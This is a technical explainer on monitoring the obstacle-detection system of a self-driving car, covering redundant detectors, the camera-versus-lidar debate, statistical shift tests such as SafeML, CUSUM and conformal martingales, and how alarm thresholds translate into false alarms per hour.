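A majority vote balances missed obstacles against needless braking, but it can fail badly under a distribution shift. If two camera networks were trained without images of timber on a road, they may both label it "road" and outvote a lidar that detects it. The system might then exclude the lidar as faulty. A vote over obstacles in the car's path should therefore give more weight to a sensor that detects a solid object than to two networks that share a camera.

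### When both detectors miss the same obstacle

Suppose the classifier misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the second detector misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 encounters.

Now suppose that 1% of encounters happen in fog, where the classifier misses 1 obstacle in 20 and the second detector misses 1 in 2. The overall miss rates stay the same, so both detectors must have lower miss rates outside fog. The classifier's miss rate outside fog is (0.001 − 0.01 × 0.05) / 0.99 = 0.000505. The same calculation for the second detector gives 0.00505.

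| Conditions | Share of encounters | Classifier misses | Second detector misses | Both miss, as a share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025 |
| Other weather | 0.99 | 0.000505 | 0.00505 | 0.99 × 0.000505 × 0.00505 = 0.0000025 |
| All | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0002525 |

The two detectors together now miss about 1 obstacle in 4,000, which is 25 times the rate from the first calculation. The second detector finds 99 of every 100 obstacles overall, but only 75 of every 100 that the classifier misses. The new rate is still based on the assumption that the two detectors' misses are independent within fog and within other weather. If both detectors miss obstacles in dense fog and neither does in thin fog, the true rate is higher.

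Improving the second detector's performance in clear weather would hardly help, because 99% of the joint misses happen in fog. If the second detector missed 1 obstacle in 4 in fog instead of 1 in 2, the joint miss rate would fall to about 1 in 8,000. If the car didn't drive in fog at all, the rate would be about 1 in 390,000. A monitor that reliably detects fog could therefore prevent more collisions than a better second detector. The same reasoning applies to ASIL decomposition.

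Designers should therefore choose a second detector that works where the classifier is weakest.

| Condition | Anomaly segmentation on the same camera | Lidar ground check | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object in good light | Often detects it | Detects it if it is high enough | Detects metal well, wood and plastic poorly |
| Low sun or darkness | Likely to fail with the classifier | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected |
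| Fog or heavy spray | Likely to fail with the classifier | Shorter range and false returns | Mostly unaffected |
| Dirt on the camera lens | Likely to fail with the classifier | Unaffected, unless its own window is dirty | Unaffected, unless ice or slush covers it |
| Picture painted on the road | May report a false obstacle | Correctly ignores it | Correctly ignores it |

Anomaly segmentation mainly helps with semantic shift, while a second sensor also helps with many kinds of covariate shift. Radar seems well suited to fog, but it usually measures height poorly, so a stationary metal object ahead could be a broken-down car, a manhole cover or a sign above the road. Many driver-assistance systems therefore ignore some stationary radar returns.

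### What the car does when the detectors disagree

*Perception Simplex* intervenes only for obstacles that the lidar check has found and the driving software has missed. Whenever either detector delivers a new result, the safety check reviews each obstacle found by the lidar check. If the driving software has also detected the obstacle, the safety check leaves the response to the planner. If not, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop, and brakes only if they could. It stops braking once the driving software detects the obstacle. In the researchers' example of a deer, the planner may then decide that hitting the deer is safer than swerving into other traffic.

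The rule never cancels an obstacle that only the classifier has found, which is sensible because the lidar check may have missed a low or dark object. For the example car, the rule needs an additional state for road that the second detector can't assess.

| Classifier | Second detector | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Obstacle | The planner responds as usual |
| Obstacle | Clear | The planner treats the obstacle as real, and the car records the disagreement |
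| Road | Obstacle in the path | The car slows down, and brakes hard if the disagreement persists until the last safe moment |
| Road | Clear | The car drives on |
| Either | Can't judge the road | The car slows down as it would in poor visibility |

The case in the third row can cause many needless stops. Steam from a manhole, spray behind a lorry and a drifting plastic bag can all return lidar points, and a rule that looks only for raised points treats them as solid. If the example car meets something like this in its path once every 10 hours and brakes hard each time, it makes 100 needless emergency stops in 1,000 hours. The requirement permits one, so the check would have to recognise 99 of every 100 such cases as harmless.

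Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on ordinary driving with a slow car and an obstacle in the next lane. They saw some extra braking but little loss of speed. One short scenario can't establish a rate for 1,000 hours, and it contained no steam or spray.

Engineers can use several differences to tell solid obstacles from harmless objects. A box stays in the same place on the road from frame to frame, while steam changes shape. Some lidars record more than one return from a beam, so they can detect the road behind thin spray. Steam and empty plastic bags reflect little radar, but so do some wooden and plastic objects, so a missing radar return isn't sufficient reason to drive on.

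Slowing down early gives the car more time for these checks. If an obstacle becomes visible at 40 m, the example car has 1.2 s before it must begin an emergency stop. If it starts to brake gently at 2 m/s² as soon as the detectors disagree, it has about 1.9 s, allowing 0.5 s for the braking to begin. The requirement permits one needless slowdown an hour, so the car could slow down for a plastic bag every 10 hours.

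### The dispute over camera-only driving

Companies disagree about whether a self-driving car needs lidar or radar. Waymo's robotaxis use lidar, radar and cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that people drive by sight, and that additional sensors can make a car less safe because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict.

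Cameras are cheap, and the car needs them anyway to read traffic lights and signs. A company that sells many cars with the same cameras can collect a lot of training data. People show that sight is enough to drive, although they crash in darkness and low sun. A camera with a neural network doesn't yet match a careful driver's eyes and judgement in every situation.

The argument about disagreement is weaker. If a lidar detects something solid and the cameras show an empty road, one of the sensors is wrong. Removing the lidar would hide a camera error without correcting it. *Connected Dependability Cage* notes that a system can't determine from redundancy alone which detector is right. Designers can deal with this by choosing the safer response in advance, as *Perception Simplex* does. This causes needless braking, and Musk's objection has some merit if the second sensor reports many false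 obstacles.

A camera-only car can still have a second detector that doesn't rely on recognising objects. Two cameras side by side see an object from slightly different directions, so software can use geometry to calculate its distance and height. This helps detect unfamiliar objects, but low sun and fog affect both cameras. According to Bansal and colleagues, measurement error grows with the square of the distance for stereo cameras but in proportion to distance for lidar. If both are accurate to 25 cm at 20 m, then at 40 m the stereo error is 1 m and the lidar error is 50 cm.

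Crash records don't settle the question, because the companies' cars also differ in their software, maps, roads and human supervision. NHTSA's open investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system in poor visibility shows why the agency is concerned about cameras in glare and fog, but it doesn't compare Tesla's cars with similar cars that have lidar.

The choice of sensors partly determines where and when a driverless car can operate. The example car has to catch 99 of every 100 dangerous misses in low sun and at night as well as in clear daylight. A camera-only version that can't do this can still be safe if it recognises the problem in time and slows down or stops. A version with lidar could often keep driving in the same light. In dense fog, both versions would have to slow down or stop.

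## Detecting a shift over many frames and many cars

Thin fog may change each camera frame too little for a single-frame monitor to raise an alarm. But the small changes are all in the same direction, so a monitor that examines a hundred frames together can detect them. The car keeps driving while the monitor collects those frames.

### SafeML and the distance between distributions

SafeML is a method for comparing recent data with the training data. *SafeML* (2020), the paper that introduced it, gives a car's obstacle detector as an example. It works with any classifier and has four steps:

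1. Engineers choose some features, such as the sharpness of a region or an activation in the network. They store the distribution of each feature in the training data, separately for "obstacle" and "road".
2. On the road, the monitor collects the same features from new frames in a buffer. It sorts them by the classifier's label, because the correct label is unknown. Timber that the classifier labels "road" therefore goes into the "road" buffer.
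3. Once a buffer is full, the monitor measures the distance between its distribution and the stored one.
4. If the distance is small, the car relies on the classifier. If it is slightly above a threshold, the monitor collects more data. If it is far above, the car switches to a fallback or asks a person to take over.

One common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. Let F_train(x) be the share of training values that are no greater than x, and F_new(x) the same share in the buffer. These are the two empirical distributions, and the KS distance is the largest gap between them:

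D = max |F_train(x) − F_new(x)|, over all values of x

Suppose 20% of the training regions have a sharpness of 40 or less, and in fog 50% of the regions in the buffer do. The gap at 40 is 0.3, so D is at least 0.3.

D is rarely zero even without a shift, because the buffer is a small sample. With n new frames and m reference frames, D exceeds 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) by chance alone in about 5% of tests. The table gives this threshold for the example car and 10,000 reference frames.

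| Frames in the buffer | Time to fill it | Distance driven | Signals when D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 s | 35 m | 0.272 |
| 100 | 10 s | 139 m | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 100 s | 1,390 m | 0.045 |

A 100-frame buffer can catch fog setting in but not the first unknown object, even if each new frame replaces the oldest one instead of the buffer being emptied every ten seconds. An object visible from 40 m leaves 12 frames before the braking deadline, and 12 frames out of 100 can change D by at most 0.12, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.137. Fog stays in view longer. If it makes every frame blurrier than anything in the training data, D passes the threshold after 14 frames, or 1.4 s, but the example car's requirement allows only 1 s for a visibility alarm.

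The 5% level also produces too many false alarms. A car that tests a fresh buffer every ten seconds runs 360 tests an hour, and about 18 of them will raise a false alarm by chance. Reducing this to the permitted one an hour requires a threshold of about 0.18. Testing several features in each class adds more false alarms.

### What the SafeML studies found

In the original experiments, the distance usually rose as accuracy fell, but it could be a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier's accuracy fell to 51% in the worst of ten test rounds, while the estimate based on the KS distance was 77% and the estimate based on another measure was 99%.

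In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2021), Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues adapted the method to photographs of German traffic signs. They compared the images pixel by pixel and ignored any distance that random resampling could explain. The Wasserstein distance, the area between the two distribution curves, gave the best accuracy estimate for three of five safety-critical signs.

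They set the buffer at 15 images and left the choice of size in practice to safety experts. In the class they examined most closely, the 60 km/h sign, the classifier also got exactly 15 of 450 test images wrong. A buffer filled only with errors is much easier to recognise than the mixture a car would collect. The pixel comparison needs every sign in the same position in its image, so it wouldn't suit a street scene. The researchers warn that buffering may make the method too slow to detect a sudden shift.

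Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, replaced the expert's guess with power analysis, which estimates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. The largest estimate was 91 frames. They added a margin of about 30% to reach 120, which matched their simulator's batches of 4 s at 30 frames a second. On the example car, 120 frames would take 12 s.

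To choose a threshold, the researchers started with the average distance between misclassified samples and the training data, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and recorded the correct and false alarms at each step. This produced a usable threshold for every measure except the KS distance. The distances also grew with the number of samples, so a threshold chosen for one buffer size doesn't suit another.

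The simulated task was to recognise whether a car was being driven safely, moderately or dangerously, which has little to do with finding obstacles. The test was also easy, because a batch counted as good if the classifier got 80% of it right and as bad only if it got everything wrong. Even so, the monitor did much worse with dangerous driving than with moderate driving. The SafeML project defines no universally safe buffer size or threshold, according to its documentation.

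Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist report the closest test to an obstacle classifier in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*. They cut vehicles, pedestrians and other objects out of street images and trained a network to sort them into 23 classes. Classes with a larger distance between training and test images tended to have lower accuracy. Accuracy for road barriers was 76%, compared with an average of 91%.

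However, the researchers drew their test images at random from an existing part of the same dataset, so the experiment included no deliberate change of weather, city or camera. They attribute the result for barriers to the variety of barriers in that class. The correlation may therefore reflect how varied each class is, and doesn't show that the monitor would detect fog. The researchers also set no threshold, and their program was too slow to run in a moving car.

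### SafeML inside a risk model

A statistical distance doesn't by itself determine what the car should do. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, fed SafeML's result into a Bayesian network, which calculates probabilities from uncertain evidence. Their simulated car followed another vehicle in a platoon and read speed-limit signs. The network used the sign, the SafeML result, the car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors to calculate the probability of each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

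When the speed and distance were acceptable and SafeML raised no alarm, the most likely state was "fully safe" at 42%, and "critical ML failure" was at 4%. A SafeML alarm raised the probability of "critical ML failure" to 54%, enough to make the car fall back to a simpler form of cruise control. These probabilities depend on the relationships the designers built into the network, so they don't measure how often the sign reader fails.

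This version of SafeML also tested single images instead of buffers, comparing each image's pixels with pixels pooled from many training images of the predicted sign. A single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than a large collection, so even an ordinary image could easily look different from the training data. In two of the eight published alarms, the classifier had read the sign correctly. The researchers regard the fallback after such a false alarm as harmless, but the example car is allowed only one needless slowdown an hour.

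### Why similar frames break the test

The KS threshold of 0.137 assumes that the 100 new frames are independent draws from the same distribution as the reference frames. Consecutive frames of a drive are far from independent. While the car waits for ten seconds behind a van, it records nearly the same image 100 times. If all 100 sharpness values are equal, F_new jumps from 0 to 1 at that value, and D is at least 0.5 wherever the value lies, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the van is ordinary.

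Frames from a moving car have the same problem to a lesser degree. If each frame's value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, 100 frames estimate the average about as precisely as five independent ones. Sampling one frame every few seconds makes the frames more independent, but at one every two seconds, a 100-frame buffer takes more than three minutes to fill.

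A short drive also covers only some of the conditions in the training data. Suppose 30% of the training frames were taken at night and are darker than all the others. Every night-time buffer then has a brightness distance of at least 0.7. Engineers can store separate references for day, night and rain, and set the threshold using whole stretches of ordinary driving instead of the formula.

### CUSUM

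A fixed buffer gives its oldest frame as much weight as its newest. A sequential test instead updates its evidence as data arrive and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A classic example is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. It takes a score s for each frame, subtracts an offset k, and adds the result to a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold b. With k = 0.4, the scores 0.3, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 produce totals of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. The total can't fall below zero, so an hour of clear weather doesn't delay the response to fog.

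Suppose the average score is 0.2 in clear weather and b is 2. Fog that raises the average to 0.6 causes an alarm after about 10 frames. Thinner fog that raises it to 0.45 takes about 40 frames, and fog that leaves it below 0.4 may never cause an alarm.

CUSUM's guarantee applies to the average time until a false alarm. If that average is 1,000 hours, roughly 1 car in 10 will have a false alarm within its first 100 hours, and every car will have one eventually. The classical theory assumes that engineers know the distribution of scores both before and after the shift, which they rarely do for shifts caused by weather or new objects.

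*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) adapts CUSUM to driving data without assuming that the distribution after the shift is known. It monitors the errors of software that predicts where other vehicles will go. Even without a shift, these errors alternated between a low and a high level. The probability of switching at each step ranged from 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway to 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians. A monitor that treats errors as independent could raise a false alarm at a busy junction.

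Their version therefore groups the errors into blocks of 50 and compares pairs of successive errors with pairs from ordinary driving. As the alarm threshold rises, the guaranteed average time to a false alarm grows exponentially, while the limit on the detection delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. In their experiments, the method cut the delay by 15% to 35% compared with other methods at a similar rate of false alarms. The shifts were artificial changes of about half a metre to recorded paths.

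An obstacle classifier is harder to monitor with a CUSUM than prediction software, which can measure its error a few seconds after each prediction, when the other vehicles have moved. The classifier's error can't be measured this way for most regions, so its CUSUM has to add up indirect signs, such as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score or disagreement with the lidar. Collecting a block of 50 frames would also take 5 s at 10 frames a second.

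### Conformal p-values and martingales

A conformal p-value ranks a whole frame in the way PLUM ranks single objects. A p-value of 0.05 means that about 5% of the reference frames look at least as unusual as the new one. Without a shift, all ranks are equally likely, so p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In fog, small values become more common.

A conformal martingale accumulates this evidence by betting against the assumption that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, in a simple version, multiplies it after each frame by

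1 + (0.5 − p)

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Without a shift, the average factor is 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, implies that an alarm set at a wealth of 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however long the monitor runs and however often it checks. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. If fog makes the p-value 0.2 in every frame, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.3 per frame and passes 20 after 12 frames.

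That calculation starts from a wealth of 1. In clear weather the wealth tends to shrink, because a factor of 1.4 followed by one of 0.6 multiplies it by 0.84. After one minute without a shift, it will typically be about a trillionth of its initial value, and the same fog will then take about 11 s to detect. After ten minutes without a shift, the fog will take about 105 s to detect.

In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) address this loss by dividing the initial wealth among many bettors, with one starting at each frame. A bettor that starts just after the fog sets in has lost no wealth on the earlier frames. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift. They also prove that no method with a fixed limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm can avoid this logarithmic growth.

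In a test on photographs, 8,000 clean images preceded a series of strongly corrupted ones. The new method's median detection delay was 51 images with 1,000 reference images, compared with 245 for an earlier method. At 10 frames a second, these delays would be about 5 s and 25 s. Computation grows slightly faster than the square of the number of frames, so a drive ten times as long takes more than 100 times as much.

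Liu and colleagues compare each frame with a fixed reference set. In older versions, every new frame joins the comparison group, so after an hour of fog another foggy frame no longer looks unusual. A fixed set avoids this but may be unrepresentative. If the reference frames are slightly too dark, ordinary frames will keep ranking as too bright. The method therefore applies a small penalty to every bet. With both the false-alarm level and the allowance for a bad reference set at 5%, the overall probability of a false alarm is at most 9.75%. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates how likely each next rank is, given the ranks so far. Its guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets.

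None of this solves the problem of similar frames. According to *WATCH* (2025), standard conformal martingales test whether data are independent draws from one distribution or at least exchangeable, meaning that every order of the data is equally likely. Frames from a drive fail this test even in ordinary conditions. Suppose tunnels make up 2% of the training data and have the most unusual scores. In a tunnel, p stays at or below about 0.02, so the wealth can rise from 1 to 20 in eight frames, even though the classifier was trained on plenty of tunnels. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies another violation of exchangeability, in which the monitored model adapts during operation and so influences the scores being tested.

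Some anytime-valid tests allow successive data to be related. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a learned function meant to certify a robot's safety. They test the claim that its value does not rise on average from one step to the next, given everything observed so far. The bets stay fair even when successive states are similar, because the tested claim is conditional on the past. To do the same for street scenes, engineers would have to specify how unusual the next frame may be, given the previous ones.

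Cao and colleagues' guarantee applies to each episode separately. If a car made 20 journeys a day and restarted its monitor for each one, with a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm per journey, it could average one false alarm a day.

### Tracking the error rate with delayed labels

A shift can be harmless, as when a new camera makes every image slightly bluer but the classifier doesn't miss any more obstacles. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore tests whether the error rate has risen significantly. The method requires correct labels for some of the data, but the labels can arrive late.

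Suppose a company accepts an error rate of up to 2%. People label a random sample of regions, and a simple betting test multiplies its wealth by 5 for each region the classifier got wrong and by 0.918 for each it got right. At an error rate of 2%, the average factor is 1, so raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 again limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

If the error rate rises to 10%, the test needs about 36 labels to raise an alarm. If the rate rises only to 4%, these bets lose on average, and the test may never raise an alarm. With smaller bets, using factors of 2 and 0.980, the test would detect the rise to 4% after about 380 labels. If labelling takes two weeks, the alarm comes at least two weeks after the shift, so the test can protect future journeys but not the current one.

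Averaging over too long a period can hide a recent rise in the error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the running risk, which is the average error since monitoring began. If the classifier gets 1% of the first 10,000 labelled regions wrong and 5% of the next 1,000, the running average is still 1.4%. To notice such a change, a company has to restart the average regularly, for instance with each season or software version.

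*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to detect harmful shifts without new labels. The method tracks how often the model's estimated error exceeds a threshold and raises an alarm when that frequency rises significantly. But the estimate has to remain reliable under the shift, and the error predictor by Zimmermann and colleagues lost most of its advantage when the data shifted.

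| Method | Guarantee about false alarms | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| KS test on one buffer | About 5% of tests signal by chance | New and reference frames are independent draws from one distribution |
| CUSUM | The average time until a false alarm exceeds a chosen value | Engineers have modelled ordinary scores correctly, including how they depend on one another |
| Standard conformal martingale | The probability of ever raising one is at most 5% | Scores are exchangeable |
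| Martingale with a fixed reference set and a penalty | The probability of ever raising one is at most 9.75% | Scores are independent draws from the reference distribution |
| Error-rate test | The probability of ever raising one while errors stay within the limit is at most 5% | Labels are correct and come from a random sample |

### Pooling weak signals from a fleet

A car that passes a particular junction twice a day takes 50 days to collect 100 passes, while a fleet of 100 such cars takes half a day. If low sun at that junction makes the monitor raise a few more alarms than usual, the fleet's combined record may show the increase even though a single car's won't.

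Pooling works only if the company groups passes by place and conditions. Suppose an alarm occurs on 6% of passes at one junction in evening sun and on 1% of all other passes. The higher rate at that junction would barely change the citywide average. Within the group for that junction and light, the company would expect 6 alarms in 100 passes instead of 1.

Six alarms could still be a coincidence. At a true rate of 1%, 100 passes produce six or more alarms in about one in 1,900 groups. A company that examines 10,000 groups will find about five of these by chance. If it requires nine alarms instead, the chance of even one false finding among the 10,000 groups is below 1%. This calculation assumes that the passes are independent. Ten cars that pass the same badly parked lorry within an hour provide evidence about the lorry rather than the junction, so the company should also count how many different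 days had alarms.

Cars in a fleet can also share what they find within minutes. This doesn't help the first car to reach the fallen timber, but if its monitor reports the location, the cars behind can slow down before they get there.

### Labelling frames without an alarm

Labelling only the frames that raised an alarm finds most of the classifier's errors, but none of the errors that the monitor failed to flag. Suppose a fleet meets a million obstacles in a month and the classifier misses 1,000 of them. The monitor raises an alarm for 5,000 obstacles, including 800 of those the classifier missed. Labelling all 5,000 reveals the 800 correct alarms and 4,200 false ones, but not the 200 missed obstacles that raised no alarm.

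If the monitor deteriorates and catches only 400 of the classifier's next 1,000 misses, the company will find half as many errors as before. It may conclude that the classifier has improved, even though only the monitor has changed.

The company therefore also has to label a random sample of the frames without an alarm. In the example, a sample of 10,000 from the other 995,000 obstacles would contain about two missed alarms. The company could then infer only that the total among all 995,000 is probably between about 24 and 720, so the monitor catches between 53% and 97% of the misses. The company would need a much larger sample to support a claim that the monitor catches 99%.

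Sampling can be more efficient if the company labels a larger share of frames where errors are more likely. It might label 1 in 10 frames that score just below the alarm threshold and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Each missed alarm found in the first group then counts as 10, and each one in the second counts as 1,000. Without these weights, the estimate would exaggerate the share of errors near the threshold.

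Nobody has a complete list of the obstacles the fleet met, because the classifier records only the ones it detects. To find the ones it misses, the cars have to save frames at random moments, and people have to search those frames for obstacles. Sampling at random times yields many frames from stops at red lights, so sampling at random points along the distance driven is usually more informative. A car's later frames can supply some labels, since a box that was hard to see at 40 m may be obvious at 10 m. A larger network can label more frames, but if it was trained on the same data as the classifier, it may miss the same obstacles.

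## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

A monitor can detect nearly every unfamiliar frame and still miss many of the classifier's errors. In light rain, the example car's camera may produce frames unlike any in the training data, but if the classifier labels them all correctly, an alarm is a false alarm. On a clear day, the classifier may label a pedestrian in a grey coat "road" in a frame that looks ordinary. If the monitor raises no alarm, that is a missed alarm. A tester who checks only whether the monitor can distinguish rain from clear weather would count both results as successes.

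### Detecting a shift and detecting an error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should detect a network's errors, but that researchers have been testing monitors on detecting out-of-distribution inputs instead. They call the inputs that a particular network handles correctly its "model scope." When they brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38% as the brightness increased. People can disagree about which of these photographs are out of distribution, but anyone with the labels can determine which predictions are wrong.

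The researchers simulated a perfect shift detector, one that rejected every shifted image and accepted every ordinary one, to find out how much it would help. They used two networks and three collections of photographs, each collection paired with nine shifted sets, for 54 combinations. The shifted sets contained new kinds of object, changes such as blur, or deliberate attacks. With new kinds of object, the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median case, because the network also made errors on ordinary images. With blur and attacks, it caught even fewer and also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly.

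On the road, the share of errors caught could be far lower than 93%, because it depends on how many of the images are shifted. Suppose a network gets 70 of 1,000 ordinary images wrong and all 1,000 images of new objects wrong. A perfect shift detector catches 1,000 of the 1,070 errors, or 93%. With only 10 images of new objects, it catches 10 of 80 errors, or 13%.

In the tests with new kinds of object, every rejection was justified because none of the network's labels was correct. This doesn't carry over to an obstacle classifier, which can correctly label an unfamiliar trailer "obstacle". An alarm about a correctly labelled trailer would be false.

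Which monitor looked best also depended on the task. Of six monitors, the one based on activation ranges caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't lead in detecting shifts. Guérin and colleagues improved this monitor by leaving out misclassified training images when recording the ranges. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such images tend to have extreme activations that widen the permitted ranges. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were correct.

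### Unfamiliar but safe: the cart and the pole

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about a whole system. They trained a small network to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Then they changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. They counted the system as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps.

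With many of these settings, the cart and pole moved in ways that were very improbable under the training conditions but stayed well within the limits. On average, the controller handled changes in mass, but it did worse under stronger gravity and with certain pole lengths. An alarm based on unfamiliarity would have sounded in the harmless cases as well as the dangerous ones.

The researchers' monitor therefore predicts the danger directly. It predicts a car's next five positions, calculates how close the car will come to an obstacle, and subtracts an allowance based on the monitor's recent prediction errors. If too little distance remains, it raises an alarm. The allowance adapts to any shift, but the share of errors exceeding it is guaranteed only as a long-run average. With the published settings, the formula guarantees that this share is within one percentage point of the 10% target only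 after about 18,100 steps, or half an hour at ten steps a second.

This monitor can't replace a monitor for the obstacle classifier, because Lin and colleagues assume that it is given the exact position of every obstacle. If the classifier labels the fallen timber "road" and no other sensor reports it, the monitor will predict that driving through it is safe. The cart-pole experiment is good evidence that unfamiliar situations and unsafe ones are not the same, but its controller takes only four numbers as input, so the experiment reveals little about how often the two differ in street scenes.

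### What defenders of shift detection can reply

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that most research in the field is about detecting new classes, but also offers a broader definition that covers inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The two tasks are nearly the same under that definition. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) accepts the field's goal but criticises its tests for penalising a detector when it flags an ordinary image that the classifier got wrong.

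A stronger defence is that the classifier may have labelled the input correctly by luck. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) separates the decision to reject an input from the classifier's prediction, on the grounds that the output may be unreliable whenever the input comes from a different source. Ten correctly labelled frames in an untested kind of fog are weak evidence that the classifier will label the next pedestrian correctly.

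Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, now recommend both kinds of monitor. They compared two monitors for a runway detector on runway images with added blur, noise, fog and other defects. One monitor checked four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and the other checked the detector's activations. Under the strongest blur, the detector was wrong on 62% of images. The image monitor caught all of these errors, while the activation monitor caught only about a fifth.

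The image monitor caught the detector's errors by rejecting every image. Under medium blur it again rejected every image, although the detector was still right on 58% of them. Rejecting every image is a poor way to find errors, though it is reasonable for deciding that the camera is unusable.

This is another reason to use a shift score only for the example car's visibility alarm. Testers should judge the braking alarm by the obstacles the classifier misses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a third criterion: whether the network's internal features include those its answer is known to depend on. A monitor can check this without the correct label, but testers would still have to measure how often the check catches an error.

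### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correctly classified frames that cause a false alarm, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct classification. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

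Two monitors with an AUROC of 0.99 can raise very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose monitor A scores 99% of errors above every correct frame and the other 1% below every correct frame. It can catch 99% of errors with no false alarms. Monitor B scores every error above 99% of the correct frames but below the remaining 1%. To catch any error, it has to raise an alarm on that 1% of correct frames, which in the example car means about 360 false alarms an hour.

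Other scores fix one error rate and report the other, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Score | Fixed in advance | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | The monitor catches 95% of errors | Share of correct frames that cause an alarm |
| FPR at 95% TPR, where "positive" means an ordinary input | The monitor accepts 95% of ordinary inputs | Share of unfamiliar inputs that cause no alarm |
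| TPR at 95% TNR, where "positive" means an invalid input | The monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs | Share of invalid inputs that cause an alarm |

*In or Out?* (2023) uses the definition in the middle row, so its "false positive rate" is the rate of missed alarms. Ferreira and colleagues use the definition in the last row. Both keep the false alarm rate at 5%, which is far too high for a car.

### From a percentage to alarms per hour

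Even a monitor with a false-alarm rate far below 5% will mostly be wrong if errors are rare. Suppose the classifier errs in a share r of frames, and the monitor catches a share c of those errors and raises false alarms on a share f of the correct frames. The share of alarms that are right is

rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

The example car's classifier processes 36,000 frames an hour. If it misclassifies 1 frame in 10,000, it makes 3.6 errors an hour on average. A monitor that catches 95% of these errors raises about 3.4 correct alarms an hour. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also raises about 360 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is correct.

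| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 360 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 49% |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 | 77% |

The table assumes that the monitor catches 95% of errors at every threshold, but in practice a stricter threshold catches fewer. The last row meets the example car's limit of one needless slowdown an hour, but the car's limit on needless emergency stops is much lower, at one in 1,000 hours.

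### Choosing the threshold

Since the requirement limits false alarms, engineers can choose the threshold using data from ordinary driving. They run the monitor on drives they didn't use to build it and raise the threshold until the false alarms fall within the limit. Then they measure how many of the classifier's errors the monitor still catches. If it catches too few, they need a better monitor, because any lower threshold would cause too many false alarms.

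The threshold can instead be tuned on examples of the expected shifts. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 24 combinations of photographs, network and monitor, and nine kinds of threat. The thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained the same threat as the test. Tuning on the eight other threats did no better than tuning on ordinary images alone by one measure, and worse by the other, even with the better tuning method for each. The paper suggests that the different threats spread the scores out too widely to indicate a good threshold for any one of them.

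These results cast doubt on published figures from studies that tune a monitor on part of the same shifted data they use to test it. A monitor tuned on fog may work well in fog but badly in low sun, and the published figure would cover only its performance in fog.

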